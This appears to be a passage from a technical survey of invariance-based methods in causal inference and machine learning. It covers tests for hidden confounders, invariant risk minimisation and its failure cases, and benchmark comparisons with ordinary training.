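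Suppose that motivation, H, is unobserved and equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the probability of employment is P(Y=1|x,h) = 0.1 + 0.3x + 0.4h, where x is 1 for people who enrolled and 0 for the others. An open town enrols 90% of motivated people and 70% of the others, while a selective town enrols 30% and 10%. Among people who enrolled, the employment rate is 0.625 in the open town and 0.70 in the selective one, because enrolment is stronger evidence of motivation there. Suppose we choose one of the towns at random and pick two residents, the first of whom enrolled. If the second also enrolled, the town is probably the open one, and the first has a job with probability 0.63. If the second did not enrol, that probability is 0.66. If H did not affect employment, the two probabilities would be equal.

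In the graph, the recruitment mechanism influences both people's enrolment. Conditioning on the first person's enrolment opens the path from that mechanism through H to the first person's employment, because enrolment is a collider on it. When there are observed covariates, the test conditions on those of both people as well. Karlsson and Krijthe prove that the dependence exists if and only if a hidden confounder does, given that

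- all environments share one causal graph,
- the mechanisms vary independently across environments,
- either the treatment mechanism or the distribution of the hidden variable actually varies,
- Y does not influence X, and the observed covariates are common causes of the two, and
- the distribution is faithful to the graph.

The second condition is the most doubtful. A prosperous town might both recruit more widely and have more jobs, in which case one resident's enrolment would predict another's employment even without a hidden confounder. A positive result therefore indicates either confounding or dependent mechanisms. Karlsson and Krijthe conclude that a negative result means there is no hidden confounder, since dependent mechanisms cause only false positives. With limited data, however, the test may miss a confounder that is present.

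There is a real risk that the test will miss confounding, because each environment supplies only one pair of people and the difference to detect can be as small as 0.63 against 0.66. The researchers repeat the test with new pairs and combine the results, which makes detection much more likely. But the repetitions reuse the same environments, so a chance correlation between two mechanisms would affect all of them. In a simulation with 500 environments and no confounding, the false-alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5% when the outcome mechanism varied. The simpler test, which assumes that p(y|x) is constant, gave more and more false alarms.

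Their 2025 paper replaces pairs of people with coefficients. In each environment, the procedure fits one regression that predicts the treatment from the covariates and another that predicts the outcome from the treatment and the covariates. It then tests whether the coefficients of the two models vary together across environments. A linear example shows why they would:

X = αC + H + U, Y = bX + gC + H + V

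Let H and U have variance one, and let all the variables on the right other than X be independent. Given X and C, the best guess of H is (X − αC)/2. The outcome regression therefore has the coefficient b + 1/2 for X and g − α/2 for C, so the coefficient of C depends on α, a parameter of the treatment mechanism. If g is 1 in three towns where α is 0, 1 and 2, the coefficient of C is 1, 0.5 and 0, whereas without the hidden confounder it would be 1 in all three.

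In linear simulations, this procedure detected confounding more often than the 2022 test for every number of environments tried. But it depends on having the right form of regression. When the true relations were quadratic and the models linear, the false-alarm rate rose above 5%. More flexible models lowered this rate again, but the procedure then detected real confounding less often.

Both papers also use records of American twins born between 1989 and 1991, treating each state as an environment. The covariates are real, but the researchers simulated the treatments and outcomes so that they would know the right answer. Karlsson and Krijthe report that the 2025 procedure detected omitted confounders more often than the methods it was compared with, and that its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. These results support the method where its assumptions hold, but provide little evidence about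 whether mechanisms vary independently in actual studies.

### One known cause of the treatment

We can use invariance to choose covariates as well as to check whether a given set is sufficient. *Finding Valid Adjustments under Non-ignorability with Minimal DAG Knowledge* (Shah, Shanmugam and Ahuja, 2021) shows that an investigator who knows one parent of the treatment can test which covariate sets satisfy the back-door criterion.

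In the job-training example, the known parent, A, might be the distance from a person's home to the training centre. The method creates an artificial environment variable E by dividing people into groups at random, with probabilities that depend on A and optionally on X. For each set C that doesn't include A, it tests whether Y is independent of E given X and C. Shah and colleagues prove that C satisfies the back-door criterion if and only if E is d-separated from Y given X and C. The proof assumes that all the covariates precede the treatment. Under a limited form of faithfulness, the investigator can infer d-separation from independence in the data.

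To see why, suppose that C leaves open a back-door path through motivation. People who live far away need more motivation to enrol, so among enrolled people with the same education, distance predicts motivation and therefore employment. X is a collider between A and the back-door path, as it was for the switch F in the derivation of rule 2. The converse follows from the earlier argument about X's parents. If A still predicts Y given X and C, then C leaves a back-door path open.

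Distance can be connected with employment in other ways, as long as C blocks those connections. But if distance affects employment directly, perhaps because remote areas have fewer jobs, no set that omits distance can pass the test. The test would then reject education alone, even if education and distance together were a valid set.

An observed environment can replace E if it influences the treatment. Towns 1 to 3 recruit differently, and p(y|x) varies between them but p(y|x,c) does not. Education (c) therefore passes the test, and the empty set fails.

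Shah and colleagues give two algorithms. One tests every subset and averages the effect estimates from the subsets that pass. The other uses IRM and is faster when there are many covariates. It trains a linear IRM model to predict Y within the treated or the untreated group, divides the covariates into two clusters by the size of their coefficients, and adjusts for the cluster with the larger coefficients. This algorithm is less closely tied to the theorem, because a covariate with a small coefficient may still be needed. In simulations with 50,000 cases, both algorithms had much smaller errors than adjusting for every covariate, and the IRM version still worked well with 65 covariates.

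The researchers also used data from a trial of childcare and home visits for premature infants. In the version they used, part of the treated group had been removed to imitate an observational study, leaving 139 treated and 608 untreated infants, and the outcome was simulated. They hid 7 of the 17 features and took birth weight as the known parent. Three of the four versions of the method estimated the effect more accurately than adjusting for all the remaining features did. The exception was IRM trained on the untreated infants, although that was the larger group.

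It is unclear whether the theorem explains this improvement. Shah and colleagues state that the simulated outcome depends on all the observed features. If birth weight affects it directly, their result implies that no adjustment set without birth weight is valid. A similar doubt applies to their study of 4,642 births, which used the mother's age as the known parent of smoking. With every version they tried, they estimated that smoking lowers birth weight by 200 to 250 grams, in line with earlier research. Adjusting for every covariate gave a smaller effect. But the true effect is unknown, and age may influence birth weight other than through smoking.

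The method also cannot handle M-bias if no observed covariate is a parent of the treatment, because the investigator then has no A to start with.

### Learning a representation to adjust for

With enough environments, we may not need a known parent. Shi, Veitch and Blei (2020), in *Invariant Representation Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation*, consider hospitals whose records contain many covariates, including some that would bias the estimate if we adjusted for them, such as a condition caused by the outcome. They use IRM to predict the outcome Y from the treatment X and all the covariates. Ideally, the predictor keeps only the information in Y's parents. If none of the parents other than X is a mediator, they form a valid adjustment set, and we can predict each treated patient's outcome with and without the treatment and average the differences.

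This works because adjusting for a harmful covariate usually gives different answers in different environments. Suppose that X is randomised and

Y = X + V, Z = X + Y + W

where V has variance one. The true effect is 1, and a regression on X alone finds it. If we add Z, the coefficient of X becomes

1 − 2 / (1 + var(W))

which is 0 in an environment where var(W) = 1 and 0.5 in one where var(W) = 3. IRM should therefore discard Z. If var(W) were 1 in both environments, the wrong answer of 0 would be perfectly stable. IRM would then keep Z, because Z makes the prediction of Y more accurate.

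Shi and colleagues tested their method, NICE, on simulated treatments and binary outcomes based on covariates from a speed-dating study. They divided each sample of 6,000 cases into three environments. In one version, they added 20 copies of a variable caused by both treatment and outcome.

| Covariates | Average error, adjusting for all | Average error, NICE |
|---|---|---|
| No harmful covariates | 0.01 to 0.07 | 0.02 to 0.09 |
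| With 20 copies of a collider | 0.26 to 0.46 | 0.03 to 0.16 |

The ranges cover twelve simulation designs. NICE removed most of the bias from the collider and made estimates only slightly worse when there was none. However, the collider's noise differed a hundredfold between environments, which is the variation that IRM requires. In another experiment, mixing the environments to make them more alike brought some of the bias back. Invariant causal prediction also excluded harmful covariates in linear simulations, but it often excluded confounders as well, so its effect estimates were worse.

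NICE requires data on all of Y's parents, and the mean of Y given those parents must be the same in every environment. If some of the covariates are mediators, NICE estimates only the direct effect of the treatment.

### Two chances to find the effect

De Bartolomeis, Kostin and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Identification of Treatment Effects from Multiple Environments*, relax the first of these requirements. The parents of X are also a valid adjustment set, so their method, RAMEN, needs only one of two conditions. Either the data include all the parents of X and the mean of X given them is the same in every environment, or both are true of Y. The investigator needn't know which condition holds.

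RAMEN looks for a set of covariates that makes the mean of either X or Y invariant. For each candidate set, it predicts X or Y from the pooled data, then checks whether any function of the set is correlated with the prediction errors in some environment. It adjusts for the set with the smallest violation of invariance, combining regression with inverse weighting.

In simulations with five environments, RAMEN consistently had smaller errors than NICE or adjusting for all covariates. When an unobserved variable disturbed the mechanism for Y but not for X, NICE did worse than adjusting for all covariates, even when the extra covariate was pure noise. RAMEN was less precise when it had to rely on the parents of X, as expected when adjusting for covariates that predict the treatment well.

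The guarantee also requires positivity, no observed mediators, and environments so varied that any invariant set predicts X or Y exactly as well as that variable's parents do. Towns 1 to 3 don't meet the last requirement because half of each town's residents enrol, which makes the mean of X invariant given the empty set. RAMEN could therefore adjust for nothing and give an estimate of 54 percentage points instead of 30. Adding Town 4, where 68% enrol, rules out the empty set and leaves only the correct answer. De Bartolomeis and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement is strict. If each environment disturbs only one variable, the number of environments must grow in proportion to the number of variables.

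### Generating counterfactual outcomes

*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (Kim, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ideas to outcomes such as images and videos. Its method, ADIGen, is designed to generate what a scene would have looked like if, for example, an object had moved faster. ADIGen learns features of the covariates and of the intervention, and assumes that the counterfactual outcome is independent of the environment given those features. It then trains a generator with an invariance penalty and a correction for confounding.

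The correction combines an outcome model with a learned weight that replaces 1/p(x|c), which is hard to estimate when the intervention has many dimensions. Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the generator's error. One term in the bound is the product of the two components' squared errors, so it is small if either component is accurate. Other terms depend on the sample size, the generator's complexity and how well the data reveal violations of invariance. The main text reports no experiments.

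Invariance does not show which covariates ADIGen should adjust for. One of the theorem's conditions is that the adjustment formula gives the distribution of the counterfactual outcome, so the covariates must be a valid adjustment set from the start. A hidden confounder that behaved identically in every environment would satisfy the invariance assumption and still bias the generated outcomes.

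## When does invariance fail to pick out causal features?

Even if IRM finds features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment, those features may not cause the label, and a predictor that uses them may not work in new environments. The features may be effects of the label, or the relation may hold only in the training environments. In some causal structures, even the features that a predictor should use have no invariant relation to the label.

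### Too few environments

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski study a model in which the label y, which is 1 or −1, produces both stable and spurious features. Given the label, the stable features have the same distribution in every environment, while the mean of the spurious features varies. All the features have Gaussian noise.

Suppose there is one stable feature, with mean y, where y is the label, and two spurious ones. The spurious features have means y and 2y in the first training environment, and 2y and y in the second. All three features have variance one, and the two labels are equally common. Neither spurious feature on its own has a stable relation to the label. But their sum s has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so the log odds of the label given s are 3s in both.

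A representation that keeps the stable feature and the sum therefore satisfies IRM's constraint exactly. The resulting classifier is right 99% of the time in training, compared with 84% for the stable feature alone, so IRM favors it. In a new environment where the spurious features have means −y and −2y, it would be right about 7% of the time. V-REx would not help, because the classifier has the same error in both training environments.

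The general construction uses a weighted sum of the spurious features whose mean, divided by its variance, is the same in every environment. That ratio determines the sum's coefficient in the best classifier. Each environment adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. If there are no more environments than spurious features, and their mean vectors are linearly independent, a solution exists. With one more environment, no such sum exists unless the weights that solve the other equations also happen to satisfy the new one. In the example, adding a third environment with means y and y would make the sum no longer invariant, but adding one with means 0 and 3y would not.

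A linear model therefore needs more environments than it has spurious features. This requirement is weaker than the one in IRM's own theorem, but an image may contain thousands of spurious features.

### Nonlinear representations

Rosenfeld and colleagues show that with nonlinear representations, a new environment need not remove any wrong solutions, although the linear result suggests that each one removes some. For each label in each training environment, their counterexample places a ball around the mean of the spurious features, large enough to contain nearly all the corresponding cases. The representation keeps only the stable features inside these balls and all the features outside them, where the classifier makes the same predictions as ERM.

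With 100 spurious features of variance one, a case typically lies about 10 from its mean. If the balls have a radius of √200, or about 14, at most four training cases in a million lie outside them. The penalty in IRMv1 depends on gradients averaged over all cases, so those few hardly affect it. But in a new environment whose means are far from all the balls, almost every case lies outside them, and the predictor is no better than ERM. If the spurious correlations reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time.

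The proof shows only that such a predictor exists. A network might never learn one with such carefully placed balls, but if it did, neither the penalty nor a training sample of ordinary size would reveal it. Training environments that covered the whole range of possible environments could rule it out, but ERM would then probably do well too.

Whether two environments are enough also depends on how the environments vary. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) proves a more favourable result for inputs with finitely many possible values. Suppose a parameter θ determines the environment and the probabilities are analytic functions of θ, which means that their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Almost any two environments are then enough to identify all the predictors that satisfy IRM's original constraint. Continuity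 alone is not enough. In one of the paper's continuous examples, a feature's relation to the label is constant for θ up to 1/4 and varies after that, so even infinitely many training environments with θ below 1/4 would not reveal the change.

### A penalty that accepts the wrong predictor

IRMv1 can also fail when the training environments contain all the necessary information. Kamath and colleagues demonstrate this with a version of Colored MNIST that has only two binary features. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape X₁ equals Y, except that its sign flips with probability α, which is the same in every environment. The colour X₂ is generated in the same way, but its flip probability β varies between environments. They use α = 0.1 instead of Colored MNIST's 0.25, and set β to 0.2 and 0.25 in the training environments, so shape is both more accurate than colour and stable.

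Consider the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ with the squared error, and write a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β. The IRMv1 penalty is zero in an environment if

w₁² + w₂² + 2abw₁w₂ = aw₁ + bw₂

The two training environments have different values of b, so the terms that contain b must balance on their own, which gives 2aw₁w₂ = w₂. One possibility is w₂ = 0, and the predictor is then either zero or aX₁. The other is w₁ = 1/(2a), in which case

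w₂² = 1/2 − 1/(4a²)

For a = 0.8, this gives two further solutions, 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂ and 0.63X₁ − 0.33X₂. The table shows half the mean squared error of each relevant predictor.

| Predictor | Training, β = 0.2 | Training, β = 0.25 | Test, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM: 0.69X₁ + 0.25X₂ | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Shape only: 0.80X₁ | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ: 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂ | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
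| Always zero | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues give 0.28 for ERM in the test environment, but the predictor they report has an error of 0.30.)

IRMv1 selects the third predictor over the one that uses shape alone because both have zero penalty and the third has lower training error. Raising λ from zero increases the weight on colour from 0.25 to 0.33, although the penalty is meant to reduce it. Adding training environments would not help as long as the average β stayed below about 0.28.

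The original constraint rejects this predictor. When X₁ = 1, the predictor returns 0.96 if colour and shape agree and 0.29 if they disagree. The true means of Y for these cases are 0.95 and 0.38 in the first training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the second. A classifier that could change each output separately would therefore change them differently in the two environments. IRMv1 only checks whether multiplying all the outputs by one constant would reduce the error. Such scaling would not help here, because the outputs are too large when colour and shape agree and too small when they disagree, and these errors offset each other.

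The practical harm is limited in this example because every predictor in the table except zero has the same sign as X₁, so they all classify equally well and differ only in confidence. The extra solutions exist only if α is below 0.146 or above 0.854, so the original Colored MNIST experiment could not have revealed them. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on images with α = 0.1, IRMv1 did about as well as ERM in the test environment, although the calculation predicts that it should do worse. A network that processed shape and colour separately showed the failure more clearly.

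Sampling error can also make IRMv1 ignore every feature if λ is too large. With α = 0.25 and three training environments, IRMv1 with a very large λ learns to use shape. But if sampling moves the observed flip probabilities by as little as 0.005, only the predictor that always returns zero has no penalty. Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose λ.

### Invariant features that are not causes

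In this example the label causes the shape, so even the correct predictor relies on an effect of the label. In Colored MNIST, the shape causes the label. If both labels are equally common, the two graphs produce the same data and IRM learns the same predictor from either, although changing the shape would affect the label only in Colored MNIST. Success on this task therefore does not show that IRM has found a cause of the label.

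Any effect of the label, like the symptom in the toxin example, can pass the test if its mechanism never changes in training. We can conclude that invariant features are causes only if, for each feature that is not a cause, some environment disturbs it enough to change its relation to the label.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) states as a proposition that any solution to IRM's objective recovers the causal features. The result depends on assuming "sufficient environment diversity", which the paper explains as environments that "span the do-distribution". If this means that the environments include interventions on every feature, the assumption rules out effects of the label that would otherwise pass as invariant. Without the assumption, the two-feature example is a counterexample, because IRM selects the shape even when the label causes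 it.

An earlier proof in the same paper assumes that invariant features are causes. Fokoué argues there that a spurious feature S must fail in some environment because "otherwise S would be invariant and hence causal". The proof of the proposition cites work by Arjovsky and colleagues and by Peters and colleagues. But Arjovsky and colleagues proved only for linear models that invariance extends to new environments, while the proposition allows any representation. Fokoué also recommends using the IRMv1 penalty in practice, which can select a predictor that violates the proposition's constraint.

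### Choosing between invariant predictors

Invariance does not guarantee low error in new environments either. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the label Y is 1 or −1, and two features, X₁ and X₂, each take the values −1, 0 and 1. In every environment, the mean of Y is 0.3X₁ given X₁ alone and 0.3X₂ given X₂ alone. The mean given both features varies across environments, so IRM can use either feature but not both.

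X₁ is zero a third of the time in every environment, so a predictor based on it has the same error everywhere. How often X₂ is zero varies between environments. If X₂ is zero less often than X₁ in all the training environments, X₂ gives the lower training error, and IRM selects it. In a new environment, X₂ might almost always be zero, and the selected predictor would then be useless.

We could rule out X₂ by requiring the joint distribution of the features and the label to be the same in every environment, not just the mean of the label given the features. Kamath and colleagues consider this too strict, because no predictor could satisfy it if the label frequencies differed between environments.

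### Structures without an invariant predictor

Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, work out when IRM's constraint matches the structure of the data. One of their examples is a network that detects an eye disease from photographs of the retina. The lighting in the room affects the photograph but not the disease. Lighting and the disease may still be associated, for instance if nurses leave the light on for patients with poor eyesight, and the strength of this association may vary between clinics.

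Wang and Veitch assume that a hidden factor such as lighting influences the input but not the label, and that this factor and the label share a hidden common cause. The environments differ only in the distribution of that common cause. An ideal predictor would use only the part of the input that the hidden factor does not affect. They prove that three families of causal graphs fit these assumptions, and that each family keeps a different distribution constant across environments.

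| Structure | Example | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: the label causes S | Detecting a disease from photographs of the retina | p(s\|y) |
| Confounded descendant: S causes the label, and the hidden common cause affects the label only through S | Predicting a disease from tests that reflect both its causes and its effects | p(y\|s) |
| Confounded outcome: S causes the label, and the hidden common cause also affects the label by another route | Predicting helpfulness votes for reviews of different kinds of product | p(s) |

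The three conditions resemble those Veitch and colleagues derived for a recorded nuisance variable, but here the investigator only needs to know which environment each case came from. IRM searches for a p(y|s) that is constant across environments, so it fits the confounded-descendant structure.

In the anticausal structure, a change in label frequencies alone changes the best predictor, as it did for the disease and its symptom. If the label causes a shape that disagrees with it 25% of the time, then when the shape is 1, the probability that the label is also 1 is 0.25 if 10% of the labels are 1, and 0.96 if 90% are.

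The confounded-outcome structure is harder. Suppose a detailed review is helpful to 80% of people who buy books and 40% of people who buy electronics. Detailed reviews may be equally common for both products, so the level of detail satisfies the condition in the table, but no single prediction is best for both. Wang and Veitch conclude that there are no guarantees here without further assumptions, such as that the effects of the text and the hidden cause add up.

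### Correcting for the share of each label

For anticausal data, Wang and Veitch propose a variant called g-IRM. It weights each training example by

p₀(y) / pₑ(y)

where pₑ(y) is the share of its label in its own environment and p₀(y) is a fixed reference distribution. After weighting, every environment has the same share of each label. With a reference of one half, the shape in the example indicates the label 1 with probability 0.75 everywhere. Wang and Veitch prove that any representation with a constant distribution given the label satisfies the corrected constraint, whatever reference one chooses.

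A test of this used a binary shape and colour in four training environments, where 10%, 90%, 30% and 70% of the labels were 1. The colour disagreed with the label in 5% to 20% of the training cases and in 90% of the test cases. Ordinary IRM still relied on colour, and the reported outputs imply a test accuracy of 42.5%. With the correction, the predictor relied almost entirely on shape and reached 75%, the best possible accuracy without colour.

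The same correction is harmful if shape causes the label. Suppose that the label matches the shape with probability 0.75 in two environments, but 90% of the shapes are 1 in the first and 10% in the second. If we weight the labels to be equally common, the probability of label 1 given shape 1 changes from 0.75 in both environments to 0.56 in the first and 0.88 in the second, so the relation is no longer invariant. In Wang and Veitch's experiment with this structure, ordinary IRM found the right predictor, while g-IRM learned to return zero for every input.

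Wang and Veitch report that researchers often balance the labels before they apply IRM and do not mention it. Balancing amounts to assuming that the label causes the features.

Even with the right representation, a predictor for anticausal data is not optimal in every environment, but the change in label frequencies limits how much its error can increase. If one label becomes three times as common, errors on cases with that label count three times as much, so the total error at most triples. All these results assume that environments differ only through the hidden common cause, and Wang and Veitch leave open how often this is true in practice.

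### Bottlenecks, wider classifiers and augmentation

Invariance can fail to pick out causal features when the stable features determine the label completely. Suppose the shape X₁ always equals the label, which is 1 or −1, and the colour X₂ is also 1 or −1 in training. A classifier that takes the sign of X₁ + 0.4X₂ makes no errors in any training environment, so no other classifier does better and it satisfies the invariance constraint. If X₂ is 5 or −5 in a new environment, the same classifier is wrong whenever the colour has the opposite sign to the shape.

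*Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) proves that combining invariance with an information bottleneck, which limits how much information the representation keeps, helps in such cases. In the example, X₁ + 0.4X₂ takes four values and X₁ only two, so a bottleneck favours shape alone. The proof restricts how the environments can differ, and the paper shows that linear classification cannot generalise without these restrictions. A bottleneck would also not favour shape over colour if colour determined the label equally well in every training environment.

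Another repair is to test the constraint against a wider family of classifiers, not only multiples of the current predictor. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) states the constraint for a general family. With the two binary features, testing against classifiers that can change each output separately would rule out the false solution that IRMv1 accepts. But a wider family brings back the nested optimisation problem that IRMv1 was meant to avoid, and sampling error makes exact invariance almost impossible. Kamath and colleagues suggest accepting a classifier if it is nearly optimal in every environment, but they describe a practical version as an open problem.

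With data augmentation, we don't have to choose between the structures. Wang and Veitch prove that, in all three, forcing the representation to be the same for every altered copy of an input gives the best predictor that ignores the hidden factor. The alterations must cover every possible value of that factor and leave the rest of the input unchanged, which is difficult to ensure. For instance, changing the colours in a photograph of a bird can turn it into a photograph of another species.

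### When the label's own mechanism changes

Most of these methods assume that no environment changes the way the label responds to its causes. Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, drop this assumption. They split the distribution of the label into two parts:

pₑ(y|x) = ρ_y(x, ψₑ(x))

The function ρ_y is the same in every environment, so we can learn it from the training data. The function ψₑ varies, but it does not involve the label, so we can estimate it from unlabelled cases in the new environment.

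In their main example, the varying part comes from an effect W of the label whose own mechanism never changes. Write g₁(x) and g₀(x) for the mean of W among cases with features x and label 1 or 0, and mₑ(x) for its mean among all cases with features x in environment e. Since mₑ(x) is an average of g₁(x) and g₀(x), weighted by the probability of each label,

pₑ(Y=1|x) = (mₑ(x) − g₀(x)) / (g₁(x) − g₀(x))

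Suppose a recession hits a new town, so the job-training probabilities no longer apply there. In every town, 90% of employed people and 10% of unemployed people own a commuter pass. If 58% of enrolled people with high education own one in the new town, their employment rate is (0.58 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.60, down from 0.80. Schölkopf and colleagues' argument allowed the same calculation for the prevalence of a disease, but here it is done separately for each value of the features.

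The method needs unlabelled data from the new environment and an effect of the label with a stable mechanism. The two means must also differ, since otherwise the formula divides by zero. With three labels, Goddard and Xiang use a second stable effect. Conditioning on the wrong features can make g₁ and g₀ vary between environments. If employers in the new town started giving passes to unemployed applicants, the estimate would be wrong, and unlabelled data might not reveal the error. Goddard and Xiang therefore rely on stable effects of the label, which must be absent if we want to interpret invariant features as causes.

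### Choosing the invariance from the data

Wang and Veitch's analysis requires the investigator to know which of the three structures produced the data. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn the structure from the data as well. Their method, SaCRL, measures how strongly a representation violates each of the three independences and gives the most weight to the one with the smallest violation. The idea is that a useful representation can satisfy the right independence, but satisfying a wrong one requires discarding information about the label.

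SaCRL assumes that one of the three structures is correct and that environments act through hidden common causes. This excludes environments that directly change how the label responds to the features, the case that Goddard and Xiang address. For two of the three measures, the proof of consistency also assumes that each variable equals a function of the conditioning variable plus independent noise. A partly random binary label cannot satisfy this if its probability depends on the features, because the values the noise can take then depend on them too.

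The environments must also vary enough to distinguish the structures. Behnam and Wang require changes in p(x), p(x|y) and p(y|x), but these changes are not enough. In the example with two binary features and equally common labels, changing β alters all three distributions, yet the shape satisfies all three independences, so we cannot tell from the data whether the shape causes the label or the label causes the shape. Both structures give the same predictor in the training environments. But if 90% of the labels in a new environment were 1, the best predictor would change if the label causes the shape, but not if the shape causes the label.

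## Do causal or invariant features predict better on real shifts?

In most tests on real data, ordinary training has predicted at least as well as methods that look for causal or invariant features. How much this counts against those methods depends on how the environments in the tests differ and on how the researchers chose settings such as the penalty weight λ.

### Seven image data sets

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who also co-wrote the original IRM paper, ran an influential early test. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2021) compared ERM with thirteen other methods, including IRM and V-REx, on seven image data sets. Two are artificial: Colored MNIST and a version of the same digits rotated by different angles. The other five contain real images from several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. They hid one environment at a time, trained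 on the rest and measured accuracy on the hidden one.

Earlier papers had used different networks and tuned them differently, so a reported gain could come from better tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave every method the same pretrained network for the real images, the same data augmentation and 20 random combinations of settings. They trained 58,000 models and repeated the whole study three times.

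They chose among the 20 combinations by three different rules:

- **Training environments:** keep the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training environments.
- **Leave one out:** hold out each training environment in turn, and keep the settings that do best on average in the environment held out.
- **Test environment:** keep the settings with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the test environment. This uses data that nobody would have in practice, so they include it only for comparison.

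The table shows average accuracy over the seven data sets. CORAL is a method that makes the correlations between features similar in every environment.

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| Leave one out | 63.2% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.2% |

ERM did better than IRM and V-REx under every rule. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that no method beat ERM by more than one point, although CORAL beat it by 1.8 points under the leave-one-out rule. They found no statistically significant improvement over ERM.

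Most of IRM's deficit under the first rule comes from one data set, DomainNet, where IRM reached 33.9% and ERM 40.9%. Without DomainNet, IRM averages 70.6% and ERM 70.9%. Using a larger network made more difference than any of the special methods. Replacing an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one raised ERM's average accuracy on the five real data sets by about five points.

### Choosing λ without test data

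Similar averages don't show that the penalties have no effect. Most of the methods behave like ERM under some settings (IRM does when λ is close to zero), and a selection rule may favour those settings.

This happened on Colored MNIST, where IRM reached 52.0% and ERM 51.5% with the first rule, averaged over the three choices of test environment. With the test-environment rule, IRM reached 67.7% and ERM 57.8%. When the environment with the reversed colours is the test environment, a classifier that follows colour is right about 85% of the time on held-out training images and one that follows shape is right 75% of the time, so the first rule rejects the settings that would make IRM succeed. The leave-one-out rule has the same problem, because colour predicts the label correctly 80% or 90% of the time, depending on which training environment we hold out.

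Poor tuning does not explain the results on real images, however. IRM was less accurate than ERM on all five data sets, by 0.7 to 13.3 points, even with settings chosen on the test environment. The largest gap was again on DomainNet, where IRM's results also varied widely between repetitions, which suggests that training was unstable.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method without a rule for choosing its settings is incomplete, since any such rule depends on an assumption about how the test environment relates to the training environments. They also doubt that their data sets are realistic, because someone who wanted to classify cartoons would collect some labelled cartoons rather than train only on photographs.

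### Causal features in tabular data

With images, a poor result for IRM may mean only that IRM failed to find the causal features. Tables of personal data allow a more direct test, because the features have names and experts can judge which are causes. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) covers 16 classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Each task has environments that occur naturally, such as different racial groups in the diabetes task.

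For each task, they used earlier research to sort the features. They called a feature causal if it almost certainly affects the label and the label is unlikely to affect it. A broader "arguably causal" set adds features that may both affect the label and be affected by it, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect it. For diabetes, the causal features are education, former smoking, sex and marital status. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also lead to weight gain. High blood pressure is anticausal, because diabetes raises the risk of it.

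| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

They trained many kinds of model on each set of features and chose the settings by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments. In all 16 tasks, the models that used all features were most accurate in both the training and the new environments, within the margin of error. Models that used the arguably causal features came second, and those that used only the causal features came last. In seven tasks, the models with only the causal features did little more than predict the more common label.

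In seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less in new environments with all the features than with only the causal ones. The one exception was hospital mortality, where the causal model had a smaller drop because it predicted the same label for almost everyone, so a small drop is not evidence that a model is useful.

Five tasks included anticausal features. Predictions from these features alone were no better than a constant prediction in the training environments, and in two tasks they were extremely bad in the new environments. But adding the anticausal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks. We would expect this if the mechanisms producing the label's effects mostly stayed the same, as with the symptom in the toxin example.

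Eight tasks had enough environments for IRM, REx and three related methods. None of these methods did better than an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. As on Colored MNIST, the selection rule may have favoured weak penalties. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of the six tasks where the researchers tried it. Another algorithm identified the number of weeks worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, although it is more likely an effect.

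The comparison partly confounds causality with the amount of information, since five features can hardly predict as well as 7,491. But the arguably causal sets are much larger, and they did not predict better than the full set of features either. Nastl and Hardt also drew 500 random subsets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set. The exceptions all came from a task about whether pupils answer a question correctly, and all left out the skill that the question tests. That skill is clearly a cause of the answer, so the exceptions don't support causal features. The researchers could not explain them.

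### Were the causes complete?

In theory, the distribution of the label is guaranteed to be invariant only given all of the label's parents. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) argue that the features in these tasks do not meet that condition. In the three tasks where the causal models had fallen furthest behind, they found that many of the features classed as causal were among those whose relation to the label changed most between environments. These included place of birth and race in the income task, and age in a task about public health insurance. For many of the other features, the relation hardly changed, so a model with all the features could rely on stable information that the causal model lacked.

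Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either Nastl and Hardt misclassified some features or unmeasured confounders were present. Another explanation is possible if we examine each feature separately, because a cause can have an unstable relation to the outcome even when we have classified it correctly and measured every confounder. In Towns 1 to 3 of the job-training example, enrolment has a constant causal effect on employment, yet the employment rate among enrolled people varies with recruitment unless we also condition on education.

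They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether each feature was stable before including it. An investigator could check this across the training environments, but invariant causal prediction does something similar, and it seldom found anything. Checking against the test environment would require labels that are usually unavailable.

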